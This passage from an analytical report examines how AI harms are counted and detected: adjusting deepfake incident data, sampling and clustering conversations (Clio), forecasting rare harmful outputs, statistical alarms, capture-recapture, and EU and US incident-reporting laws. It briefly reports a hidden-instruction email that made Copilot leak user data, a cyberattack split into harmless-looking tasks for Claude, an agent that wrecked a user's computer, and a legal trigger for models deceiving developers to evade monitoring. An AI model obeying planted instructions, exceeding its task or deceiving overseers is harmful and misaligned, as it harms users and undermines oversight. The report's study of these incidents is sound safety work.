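Before assigning a phase, the researchers try to remove several distortions from the count. Their deepfake study shows how.

The first step is to correct for reporting delay. Since 2021, about 97.7% of recorded deepfake incidents have been reported within four months of happening, so the researchers scale up the counts for the last four months. For example, if 80% of incidents are normally reported within a month, a count of 8 after one month means there were probably 10.

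The researchers then adjusted for exposure using GitHub stars, which are a kind of bookmark. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight after 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.

The researchers then measure media attention by how often people search Google for "deepfake". A regression predicts the number of incidents each month from the exposure index, the searches and a smooth trend over time. The researchers call the gap between the actual and predicted numbers, on a logarithmic scale, "excess risk".

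Finally, the change-point algorithm that they also used on the self-driving records divides the series into stretches separated by breaks. Adding breaks improves the fit to any series, so the algorithm penalizes each one. A higher penalty produces fewer breaks.

### The deepfake result

Abraham and colleagues applied these steps to 296 deepfake incidents in AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. They found a break in March 2022, and excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean over the remaining 43 months. They describe this as a shift from a dormant phase to an endemic one, with no outbreak in between. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so they see the earlier break as evidence that the adjusted series can reveal a change before the count does.

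That would be valuable if the date were reliable, but it shifted with the settings of the analysis. The main analysis used a 24-month half-life for the stars, which put the main break in September 2021. Half-lives of 6 and 12 months moved it to February 2022. A lower penalty produced five stretches instead of three, with the jump to a high level in January 2023. These results all show a change between late 2021 and early 2023, but they don't support a particular month.

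The proposed cause doesn't fit either. Abraham and colleagues say the March 2022 break coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But Roop's GitHub repository dates from 28 May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. That is more than 14 months after the break and nearly five months after the alternative date of January 2023. In their own list of tools, the researchers associate Roop with a "viral explosion" in 2023. Roop may have contributed to later incidents, but it cannot have started the rise.

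### What the plateau measures

GitHub stars are a doubtful measure of exposure. Someone can star a tool without using it or use it without starring it, and many people make deepfakes with commercial apps that have no public code. The index covers the eight leading tools as of December 2025, so it could miss tools that were popular earlier and then disappeared. Six of the eight alter faces or video and only two clone voices, although voice cloning matters a great deal in fraud. At best, stars measure how available the tools are, which is weak evidence of how many people a fraudster contacts.

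The weakness matters most at the end of the series. In the version with five stretches, recorded incidents averaged 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest level in the data. But because stars had also increased, excess risk was close to its historical average, and those months count as "rare, mitigated" under the phase rules. The researchers leave open whether risk per use had really returned to normal or the denominator had just grown faster than the incidents. The incident count is the better measure for deciding how many fraud investigators to hire.

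The adjustment for media attention may also hide some real harm. A wave of convincing scams would lead more people to search for "deepfake", and the regression could then attribute part of the increase in incidents to publicity. The smooth time trend causes a similar problem because it absorbs steady growth. The 43-month plateau therefore shows that incidents stayed somewhat above what a model with a built-in trend predicted, not that deepfake harm held steady.

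The researchers also chose the "unmitigated" label themselves. Their six-phase rules classify the period after March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", because excess risk was moderate and declining slightly. They changed this to "unmitigated", arguing that no outside intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their objection to the automatic label is reasonable, since the rules use only the level and slope of the series, not information about safeguards. But for the same reason, the series doesn't show that safeguards failed.

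Their test of 22 interventions is inconclusive. It compares average excess risk in the three months before and after each one. TikTok's policy change in August 2020 preceded a large and statistically significant fall, which the researchers interpret as a success. But AIID was then recording only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so a three-month window would contain fewer than one on average. A rise almost as large followed when Facebook launched a deepfake-detection contest, and few people would conclude that the contest caused more harm.

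The data also don't show whether the harm is still growing. The researchers' three forecasting methods projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The finding that AIID recorded far more deepfake incidents after 2022 than before seems secure. For the more specific claims, Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts weigh the model's output rather than treat it as conclusive.

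### When a steady total hides a change

Even if the data were perfect and the total stayed flat, one variant could be replacing another, as in this invented example of deepfake fraud.

| Quarter | Cloned-voice calls | Fake advertisements | Total | Advertisements' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 6 | 120 | 5% |
| 2 | 108 | 12 | 120 | 10% |
| 3 | 96 | 24 | 120 | 20% |
| 4 | 72 | 48 | 120 | 40% |

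A change-point algorithm would detect no change in the total. But fraud through advertisements is doubling every quarter, and the decline in cloned-voice calls can offset that growth only until too few calls remain. If fraud through advertisements keeps doubling, it will reach 192 cases in quarter 6, and the total will rise sharply even if the calls have stopped. Anyone who saw only the total would think a stable problem had suddenly got worse.

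The advertisements' share shows the replacement even without exposure figures. But a share can move differently from the count behind it, as with the OECD's shares of news coverage, so a monitoring team should publish both. A new variant's share will also be too high if journalists prefer to cover new scams.

Harm rates can mislead in a similar way. Consider two kinds of chatbot, again with invented numbers.

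| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots: conversations | 1 million | 9 million |
| General chatbots: share with a bad response | 20% | 22% |
| Companion chatbots: conversations | 1 million | 1 million |
| Companion chatbots: share with a bad response | 60% | 70% |
| All chatbots: share with a bad response | 40% | 27% |

Both kinds of chatbot have become more harmful, but the overall rate has fallen, only because most of the new conversations were with the less harmful kind. Since exposure has risen while the overall rate has fallen, the trajectory counts as mitigating. The self-harm estimate could be wrong in the same way because it treats all chatbots alike. The researchers recognise this and suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for platforms such as Character AI, whose monthly users grew from 28 million to 45 million between 2024 and 2025.

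A harm can also change in severity while the number of incidents stays flat. When Abraham and colleagues weighted AIID's self-driving incidents by severity, a straight line fitted to the monthly scores sloped slightly upward (p = 0.078), while one fitted to the unweighted counts was nearly flat. Only three incidents had the highest weight assigned to any of them, so the upward slope is a reason to keep watching rather than evidence of growing danger.

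A report that breaks cases down by variant should give the number of cases for each variant, the exposure where measurable, and the date of any fix. It also needs a row for cases that match none of the listed variants. Without one, staff will tend to put each new kind of case under the closest existing heading, and an old variant will seem to be growing when a new one has appeared.

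## How can new variants be found early?

A row for unmatched cases is useful only if some of those cases reach the monitoring team. By the time a journalist reports on a new variant, people may have been using it for months. To find it sooner, the team has to look directly at how people use AI systems, or spot patterns across reports that nobody has yet connected.

### Reading a sample of conversations

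Reviewing a random sample of conversations can reveal harms that no user has reported, but finding no cases of a harm is weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 conversations and find no cases. If the harm occurs in a share p of all conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%. Statisticians call this method the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A billion conversations could still include about 300,000 cases.

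The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every case. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%. They may recognise a much smaller share when they have never seen that form of harm before.

Larger samples also speed up detection less than one might expect. Suppose a variant starts in one conversation in ten million and doubles every week. A team that reads 100,000 random conversations a week can expect to see three cases in a week once the variant reaches 3 in 100,000, which takes a little over eight weeks. Reading ten times as many conversations would bring this forward by just over three weeks.

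A team that knows where trouble is likely can find more cases there than in a random sample. Public-health agencies ask selected "sentinel" clinics to report on their patients in detail, and an AI company can similarly concentrate on one group of users. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, but only among the 2% of conversations that involve a new tool. A random sample of 20,000 conversations has an 18% chance of including a case, whereas 20,000 conversations involving the tool would include ten on average. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's staff examined a large sample of conversations in which its model Claude was operating a computer, when the company released a version that could do so in October 2024. A sentinel sample will miss a variant that appears among users the team didn't think to watch.

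### Grouping conversations by topic

Conversations are private and too numerous for people to read, so Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in them without showing analysts the text. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and description. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

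Clio can find misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them. Several schemes that Clio found varied their wording enough to escape a simple search for repeated text.

The tool can also show which forms of a harm get past a filter. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations with high scores that Anthropic's safety classifiers seldom flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. However, the researchers treated the model's scores as correct, so this method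 would not reveal a variant that both the model and the classifiers missed.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Its privacy protections make rare behaviour even harder to find, because the ordinary version discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's safety staff can run Clio without that minimum and link the results to individual accounts, but outside researchers can't.

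In 2026, three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations using Clio, which Anthropic had renamed Anthropic Insights. They saw only categories and the percentage of conversations in each, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, a category would have to cover at least 0.02% of a 250,000-conversation sample to appear. A variant could therefore occur nearly 200,000 times in a billion conversations without appearing as its own category.

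Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of categories in each study, and the company told the researchers which ones it changed and why. Anthropic has good reason not to publish working evasion methods, but those categories would be among the most useful to anyone tracking new variants.

The outside researchers also had trouble checking their results. They wrote questions, which Claude answered for each conversation. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and nobody could compare the answers with the conversations. The researchers practised on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with AI, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data.

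Even aggregated results may expose individuals. Annamalai and colleagues used a local copy of Clio to recover the medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted. A privacy audit of the 2026 pilot found no way to identify users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover the possibility that outside researchers, or people they know, could plant conversations to extract someone's data. Stricter limits on what leaves the system would reduce that danger but would also hide small groups for longer, and a new variant usually starts as one.

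### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a model will fail at large scale before they have seen it fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A prompt that almost always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in a million tries. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, which shows how close the prompt comes to causing harm even if every answer in the test was safe.

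Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. To forecast, they estimate that factor from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and assume that the pattern continues.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, Q(10,000) will be about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and Q(100,000) will be about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. The developer can then expect the worst of 100,000 such prompts to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although the worst prompt in the test did so only about once in 10,000.

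Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

These tests drew both sets of prompts from the same source. In real use, as Jones and colleagues point out, attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. Schwarzer and Niekum's later test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) suggests that the method can fail on natural prompts even without such changes. They used real prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one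 example they chose to illustrate a large error.

In their mathematical analysis, one cause of forecast error is that a rare kind of prompt can be missing from the test set but present in real use, so the forecast covers only the other kinds. This matters a great deal for new variants. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the errors on new prompts from the same source, but it probably wouldn't help with a kind of prompt that was also missing from the training data.

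So the method is better at forecasting rare failures in familiar forms than at forecasting new forms. But Jones and colleagues also suggest using it to monitor a model already in use. If this month's worst prompts score far higher than forecast from last month's prompts, people may have started using the model in a new way.

Measuring elicitation probabilities can take a lot of compute, because a harmful answer may appear only after thousands of tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

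Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, the answer counts as a thousandth of a case. This method gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that another is safe. However, they report that estimates from many requests can predict the risk from untested requests.

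### Unusual patterns in reports

Where a team can't see how people use a system, it can look for odd patterns in complaints and incident reports. Drug-safety agencies face the same problem, since they receive reports of side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug. One of their tools, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of one product's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for all other products.

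Suppose 12 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention that it invented a medical diagnosis, compared with 30 of 3,000 reports about all other chatbots. The first share is six times the second (6% versus 1%). That difference would justify reading the 12 reports, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot's users are six times as likely to receive an invented diagnosis, because the calculation doesn't include how many people use each product.

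The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If a billing error led to another 400 reports about the same chatbot, the share would fall to 12 in 600, or 2%, and the ratio would fall to 2, although the invented diagnoses were just as common as before. The method requires a named product, which investigators often can't supply for deepfake fraud. A team could instead compare periods, for example by checking whether a larger share of fraud reports mention video calls this month than in earlier months.

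Checking more combinations of product and complaint produces more false alarms. With 50 products and 40 types of complaint, there are 2,000 ratios to check. If each had a 2.5% chance of looking unusually high by luck, about 50 would do so even if nothing was wrong.

A cumulative-sum alarm looks for a small but persistent rise. Each week the team adds the number of reports above the usual level to a running total:

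S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k).

Here x_t is this week's count, m is the usual count, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit, h. In this invented example, m is 10, k is 2 and h is 10.

| Week | Reports | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 11 (alarm) |

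No single week stands out. Assuming reports arrive independently, an alert set at three standard deviations above the usual weekly count would require 20 reports in a week.

With these settings and no real change, one series would produce a false alarm roughly once every four years, so a team tracking 50 variants would get about one a month. Raising h would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. The alarm also doesn't show whether a rise comes from more harm, more use or more publicity. If the team monitors only the total, it will miss one variant replacing another, so it should also apply the alarm to each variant and to the unmatched cases.

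Software can find unmatched cases automatically by measuring how much each report differs in meaning from the known variants. The team might set the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary reports exceed it. With 5,000 reports a month, they would then read about 50 and look for several that resemble one another. Clio's grouping method is less suited to this task because it puts every conversation in the nearest group, so an unfamiliar one can end up among ordinary ones.

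Reports of a new variant can look like reports of a known one. If fraudsters keep their script but switch to a tool that defeats a bank's voice check, victims will describe the same kind of phone call as earlier victims did. An old scam may also look like a new variant when it appears in a language that is new to the database.

### Reports from people

Automatic monitoring misses many failures that people notice. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that large numbers of alerts create a lot of work for the staff who check them, and note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which could reveal a dangerous condition before anyone gets hurt.

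Public posts may partly fill this gap for AI agents, though they are better for discovering variants than for counting them. In 2024, for example, Buck Shlegeris posted about an agent with access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A team that regularly searched for such posts could learn of new kinds of misbehaviour before newspapers covered them. But the people who write them are probably more technical than most users, and they are more likely to share a strange or funny failure than a dull one. Posts can also be exaggerated or invented. If the number of posts doubled, agents might be misbehaving more, more people might be using them, or one popular post might have inspired others.

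### Estimating how many cases are missing

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many cases appear on neither. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. If one list has n1 cases, another has n2, and m cases are on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose two databases contain 120 and 90 cases of a harm, with 60 in common. The first database has 60 of the second's 90 cases, or two-thirds. If it also has two-thirds of all cases, there are about 180 in total. Together the databases contain 150 different cases, so about 30 would be missing from both.

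The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. This is a bad assumption for AIID and the OECD's AIM, since both rely heavily on news reports. Suppose there were 600 cases, but only 180 made the news. Two databases that drew independently on the news could still have 120 and 90 entries with 60 in common. The formula would again give 180, the number of cases in the news, and miss the other 420. Adding a third database that used the same newspapers wouldn't help.

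A list from a different kind of source, such as bank complaints, would work better, because victims can complain to a bank without any journalist hearing of it. Even then, large losses may be more likely to reach both the bank and the news, which would still make the estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if one list mostly covered cases in English and the other mostly cases in Chinese, because few cases would be on both.

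Matching errors also have a large effect on the estimate. If the team failed to recognise 10 of the 60 shared cases because the two lists described them differently, m would be 50 and the estimate would rise to 216. When a variant is new, the lists may have no cases in common, and the formula then cannot produce an estimate.

### Tracing which variant came from which

When a team finds a new variant, it will want to know whether someone adapted it from an old one. If so, the team could look for other variants from the same source, and a fix aimed at what they share might stop several at once.

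Genomic surveillance finds new variants of a virus early by comparing mutations. Viruses that share several unusual mutations probably had a common ancestor, and a virus with all of those mutations plus a new one probably came later in the same line.

Accidental details in scam scripts or prompts could play the role of mutations. Suppose one script misspells a bank's name, a second has the same misspelling and an invalid postcode, and a third has both mistakes and names a different celebrity. The simplest explanation is that each fraudster copied the previous version. Details that make a scam work are weaker evidence of copying, because two fraudsters could independently discover that a tight deadline makes people pay. Clio found an identical, complex prompt structure across many accounts requesting explicit role-play, which was good evidence of a link because such a complex match was unlikely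 to be a coincidence.

Fraudsters can remove such traces by asking a language model to rewrite the script. Bank accounts and web addresses may stay the same, but they identify the people running a scam rather than where their technique came from. Dates can also mislead, because the script that investigators find first may not be the oldest.

For AI agents, direct records would be better than inference from similarities. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators on request. These records are meant to help explain the causes of individual incidents, but they could also show where an agent got a harmful instruction.

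Ezell and colleagues mention a case in which testers used an email containing hidden instructions to get Microsoft's Copilot agent to reveal a user's sensitive information. An investigator who had the text of such an email could search for it in other agents' logs. With only a news report that an agent had leaked data, the investigator couldn't tell whether two leaks came from the same instruction. Public databases usually lack the text because, as Ezell and colleagues note, reporting to them is voluntary and the records may be sensitive.

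### Looking for precursors in routine work

The methods described so far look for harm or behaviour close to it. The framework in *Toward AI epidemiology* instead looks for weak or improper recommendations in ordinary professional work, before they harm anyone. It was inspired by researchers who linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism.

The framework reduces each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight fields:

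- the task, the AI's recommendation and the reasons it gave;
- how serious the harm would be if the recommendation were wrong;
- how well the recommendation fits the relevant policies, and how well the evidence supports the reasons;
- whether the professional overruled the AI, and what they did instead.

A second AI model fills in most of these fields and gives each score as high, medium or low. In the paper's lending example, an AI system recommends rejecting a mortgage because the applicant has had a short career. The recommendation complies with the bank's policy, but the second model gives it a low score for evidence because research shows that short employment only weakly predicts default after accounting for income stability. One such case might mean little, but if the same poor reason appeared in hundreds of applications, the bank could act before wrongly rejecting many more people.

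When one category splits into two, the framework also records the original category for each new one. Analysts can then study the new categories separately or add them together to continue the old series.

So far, the evidence shows only that the scores are fairly repeatable. The paper reports a test with 19 fictional rheumatology patients, each with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. A judging model scored the 57 plans twice and gave the same score for policy 84% of the time and for evidence 81% of the time. The paper leaves it to later studies to test whether the judge agrees with a panel of experts and whether low scores predict harm.

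There is already some reason for caution about the second point, because the specialists' plans scored no higher on evidence than those of GPT-3.5 and slightly lower than those of GPT-4. The paper attributes this to the judge looking for support only in the treatment guideline it had received, while the specialists gave brief reasons and sometimes relied on other evidence. The score therefore measures agreement with the guideline rather than the quality of the treatment. A new variant of a harm could score well by following an outdated guideline.

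Overrulings are also an unreliable signal because professionals can see the scores and may overrule the AI more often when a score is low. The framework is meant only for settings with an identifiable body of evidence, written policies and accountable human reviewers. It might help a hospital or bank monitor its own AI systems, but it would not detect a fraudster's phone call.

### Who can use these methods

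Outsiders can calculate reporting ratios and capture-recapture estimates from public records. They can also forecast rare failures if they can test a model thousands of times. But only a provider can sample from all the conversations on its service, and it decides what to look for and what to publish. Voice-cloning tools downloaded to people's own computers may leave no usage records to sample.

Sidhu and colleagues add that the signs of an incident may be spread across a model's developer, a cloud company and the businesses that build products on the model, so none of them sees the whole pattern. A company sharing its findings would also have to protect its users' privacy.

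A company could publish some useful figures without releasing any conversations: the number it sampled at random, the number of harmful cases found, and the share of planted test cases its reviewers recognised. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations, found no harm and recognised 80% of the test cases, an outsider could calculate an upper limit of 3/(10,000 × 0.8), or about 0.04%, on the share of conversations that were harmful. The test cases would have to include forms of the harm the reviewers had not seen before, since otherwise the 80% would apply only to the old variants.

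## Do reporting rules capture harms of this kind?

A company that finds a new variant of a harm in its users' conversations can usually keep the finding to itself unless a law requires a report. Several governments now have such laws for some AI companies. How much these laws help with a harm that keeps changing form depends on what triggers a report, whether anyone has to add up repeated small events, and whether outsiders see the data.

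### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and any other serious incident within 15, but they don't have to report near misses.

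Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may cover few systems before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 73 is in another chapter, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force apply from 2 August. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*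 instead lists the reporting duty as already applicable to AI in some regulated products.

Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. The high-risk duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring model released in November 2027 without its provider ever having to report an incident. The exemption might also discourage thorough repairs, since a significant design change would bring the system under the Act.

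Article 72 looks more promising for recurring harms because it requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, following a written plan. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Companies can therefore tailor their monitoring to their products, but their figures may not be comparable with each other.

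Separate duties, in force since August 2025, cover general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, also commits signatories to monitoring models after release. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) says the Code specifies four high-risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. The paper also notes that the Act recognises that harm can spread "at scale across the value chain" but has no working procedure for detecting a pattern across incidents.

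Incident reports under the Act go to authorities, not the public. A company that builds both a high-risk system and the model behind it usually reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. One office receiving reports from many countries could at least notice similarities among them. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, unlike researchers and journalists, also have the power to request documents from the authorities, so an equality body investigating biased hiring could probably see relevant reports.

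### One system and one occurrence

In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on how Article 73 should work in practice. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. Their example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose, with no explicit agreement and no need for any one algorithm to malfunction.

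Another of their examples is a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless, and Claude carried them out without knowing the purpose. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that this would not clearly be reportable, because the harm came from the tasks in combination. Gomez and colleagues treat the attack as one severe event, and it was among the easiest cases for their reporting criteria. Both views are reasonable, since the answer depends on whether "incident" means a single task or the whole campaign. Guidance that companies should report whole campaigns could settle this. The petrol prices are a harder case because there was no campaign and nobody was in charge.

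In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version of the guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The criticism concerns the draft, so the final version could address some of it. The Omnibus does not address it, because it changed neither Article 73 nor the definition of a serious incident. A broader definition would not be hard to write, since the OECD's definition already covers a "series of events".

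A provider may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This saves paperwork when each incident is serious enough to report, but it doesn't make a large number of minor incidents count together as a serious one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four triggers:

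- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury (Gomez and colleagues add property damage);
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last trigger requires no actual harm, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 serious injuries in 60 unrelated conversations, the total would exceed 50 but no single incident would. Gomez and colleagues find no provision for adding such cases together.

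New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version set its own thresholds, including death or serious injury to 100 people, but the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Reports from the two states should therefore be easier to compare, though both will omit the same accumulating harms.

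California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under EU law but that future attacks may not be. GovAI also points out that the public learned of this and similar incidents from independent research, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved, rather than through the reporting laws.

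### The case for severe-event thresholds

A high threshold for a single event has advantages. A company can tell fairly easily whether 50 people have been hurt, and an emergency office that receives only a handful of reports can act on each within hours. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's trigger for breaches of fundamental rights as hard to test. A developer would have to identify every relevant legal obligation, then work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data.

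Reporting every small event would also overwhelm the recipients. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. One report per person per week would mean about 50 reports a minute. Nobody could investigate that many, and an urgent report could easily get lost.

But these are arguments against sending small events through an emergency channel. They don't apply to a quarterly total of small events, which an analyst could read without investigating each case. A regulator could keep the severe-event rule so that severe events are reported quickly, and collect the totals separately.

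The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, require a firm to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The thresholds for reporting include an effect on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, and a financial impact above €100,000. Combining incidents this way would help when one faulty product fails repeatedly, but it would work less well for deepfake fraud, whose variants have no single root cause. To capture a class of harm, a rule has to combine events by type of injury as well as by cause.

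### Investigations, and harms beyond frontier models

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, better ways to identify whose agent did something, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Companies that report early and candidly would get some legal protection, initially in a pilot. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, show that they had made the changes, and share the lessons with the industry.

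That last proposal could help with harms that return after a fix, particularly if the follow-up tested forms of the harm that the fix's designers had not seen. Independent investigation is less suited to recurring harms because it is expensive and GovAI reserves it for serious cases. A regulator could instead investigate a random sample from a large class of minor cases, perhaps 20 a year. Legal protection could shield a careless company. The seven headline recommendations do not include requesting exposure data or regular totals.

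Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to limiting reports to frontier developers. They wrote the memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University in response to the RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can run locally could power a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see what people do with a downloaded copy.

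Matias and Zhang therefore propose judging risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and collecting reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy it. This fits recurring harms much better, because a harm can move from a large company's product to a small one's. It would also put duties on many small firms, some of which may not know which model they are using. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting common standards for them. Even then, useful reports of deepfake fraud would have to come from banks, platforms and victims.

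### Continuous reporting in medicine

Hospitals have long reported problems that fall well short of a disaster. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has run a free and confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it explicitly extended the network to AI errors, malfunctions and near misses (ECRI, 2026). A clinician can report any suspected error, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate, share their findings with the clinician, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

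A reporting network with no severity threshold can reveal that several minor reports describe the same fault. ECRI publishes warnings and annual lists of hazards but keeps the reports themselves confidential. That is a reasonable trade-off, since staff may be reluctant to report a mistake that could end up in a newspaper.

Like an incident database, the network can't show how common AI errors are. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality or safety. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This is a share of respondents, not of patients or AI outputs. The 35% who were unsure may matter most to anyone designing a reporting rule, because people can't report errors they don't recognise.

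EU medical device law comes closer to capturing recurring harms. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, and they must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain less serious ones, even if none of these would require a report on its own. The law would not cover an ordinary chatbot that someone asks for medical advice.

### When should an incident trigger an international response?

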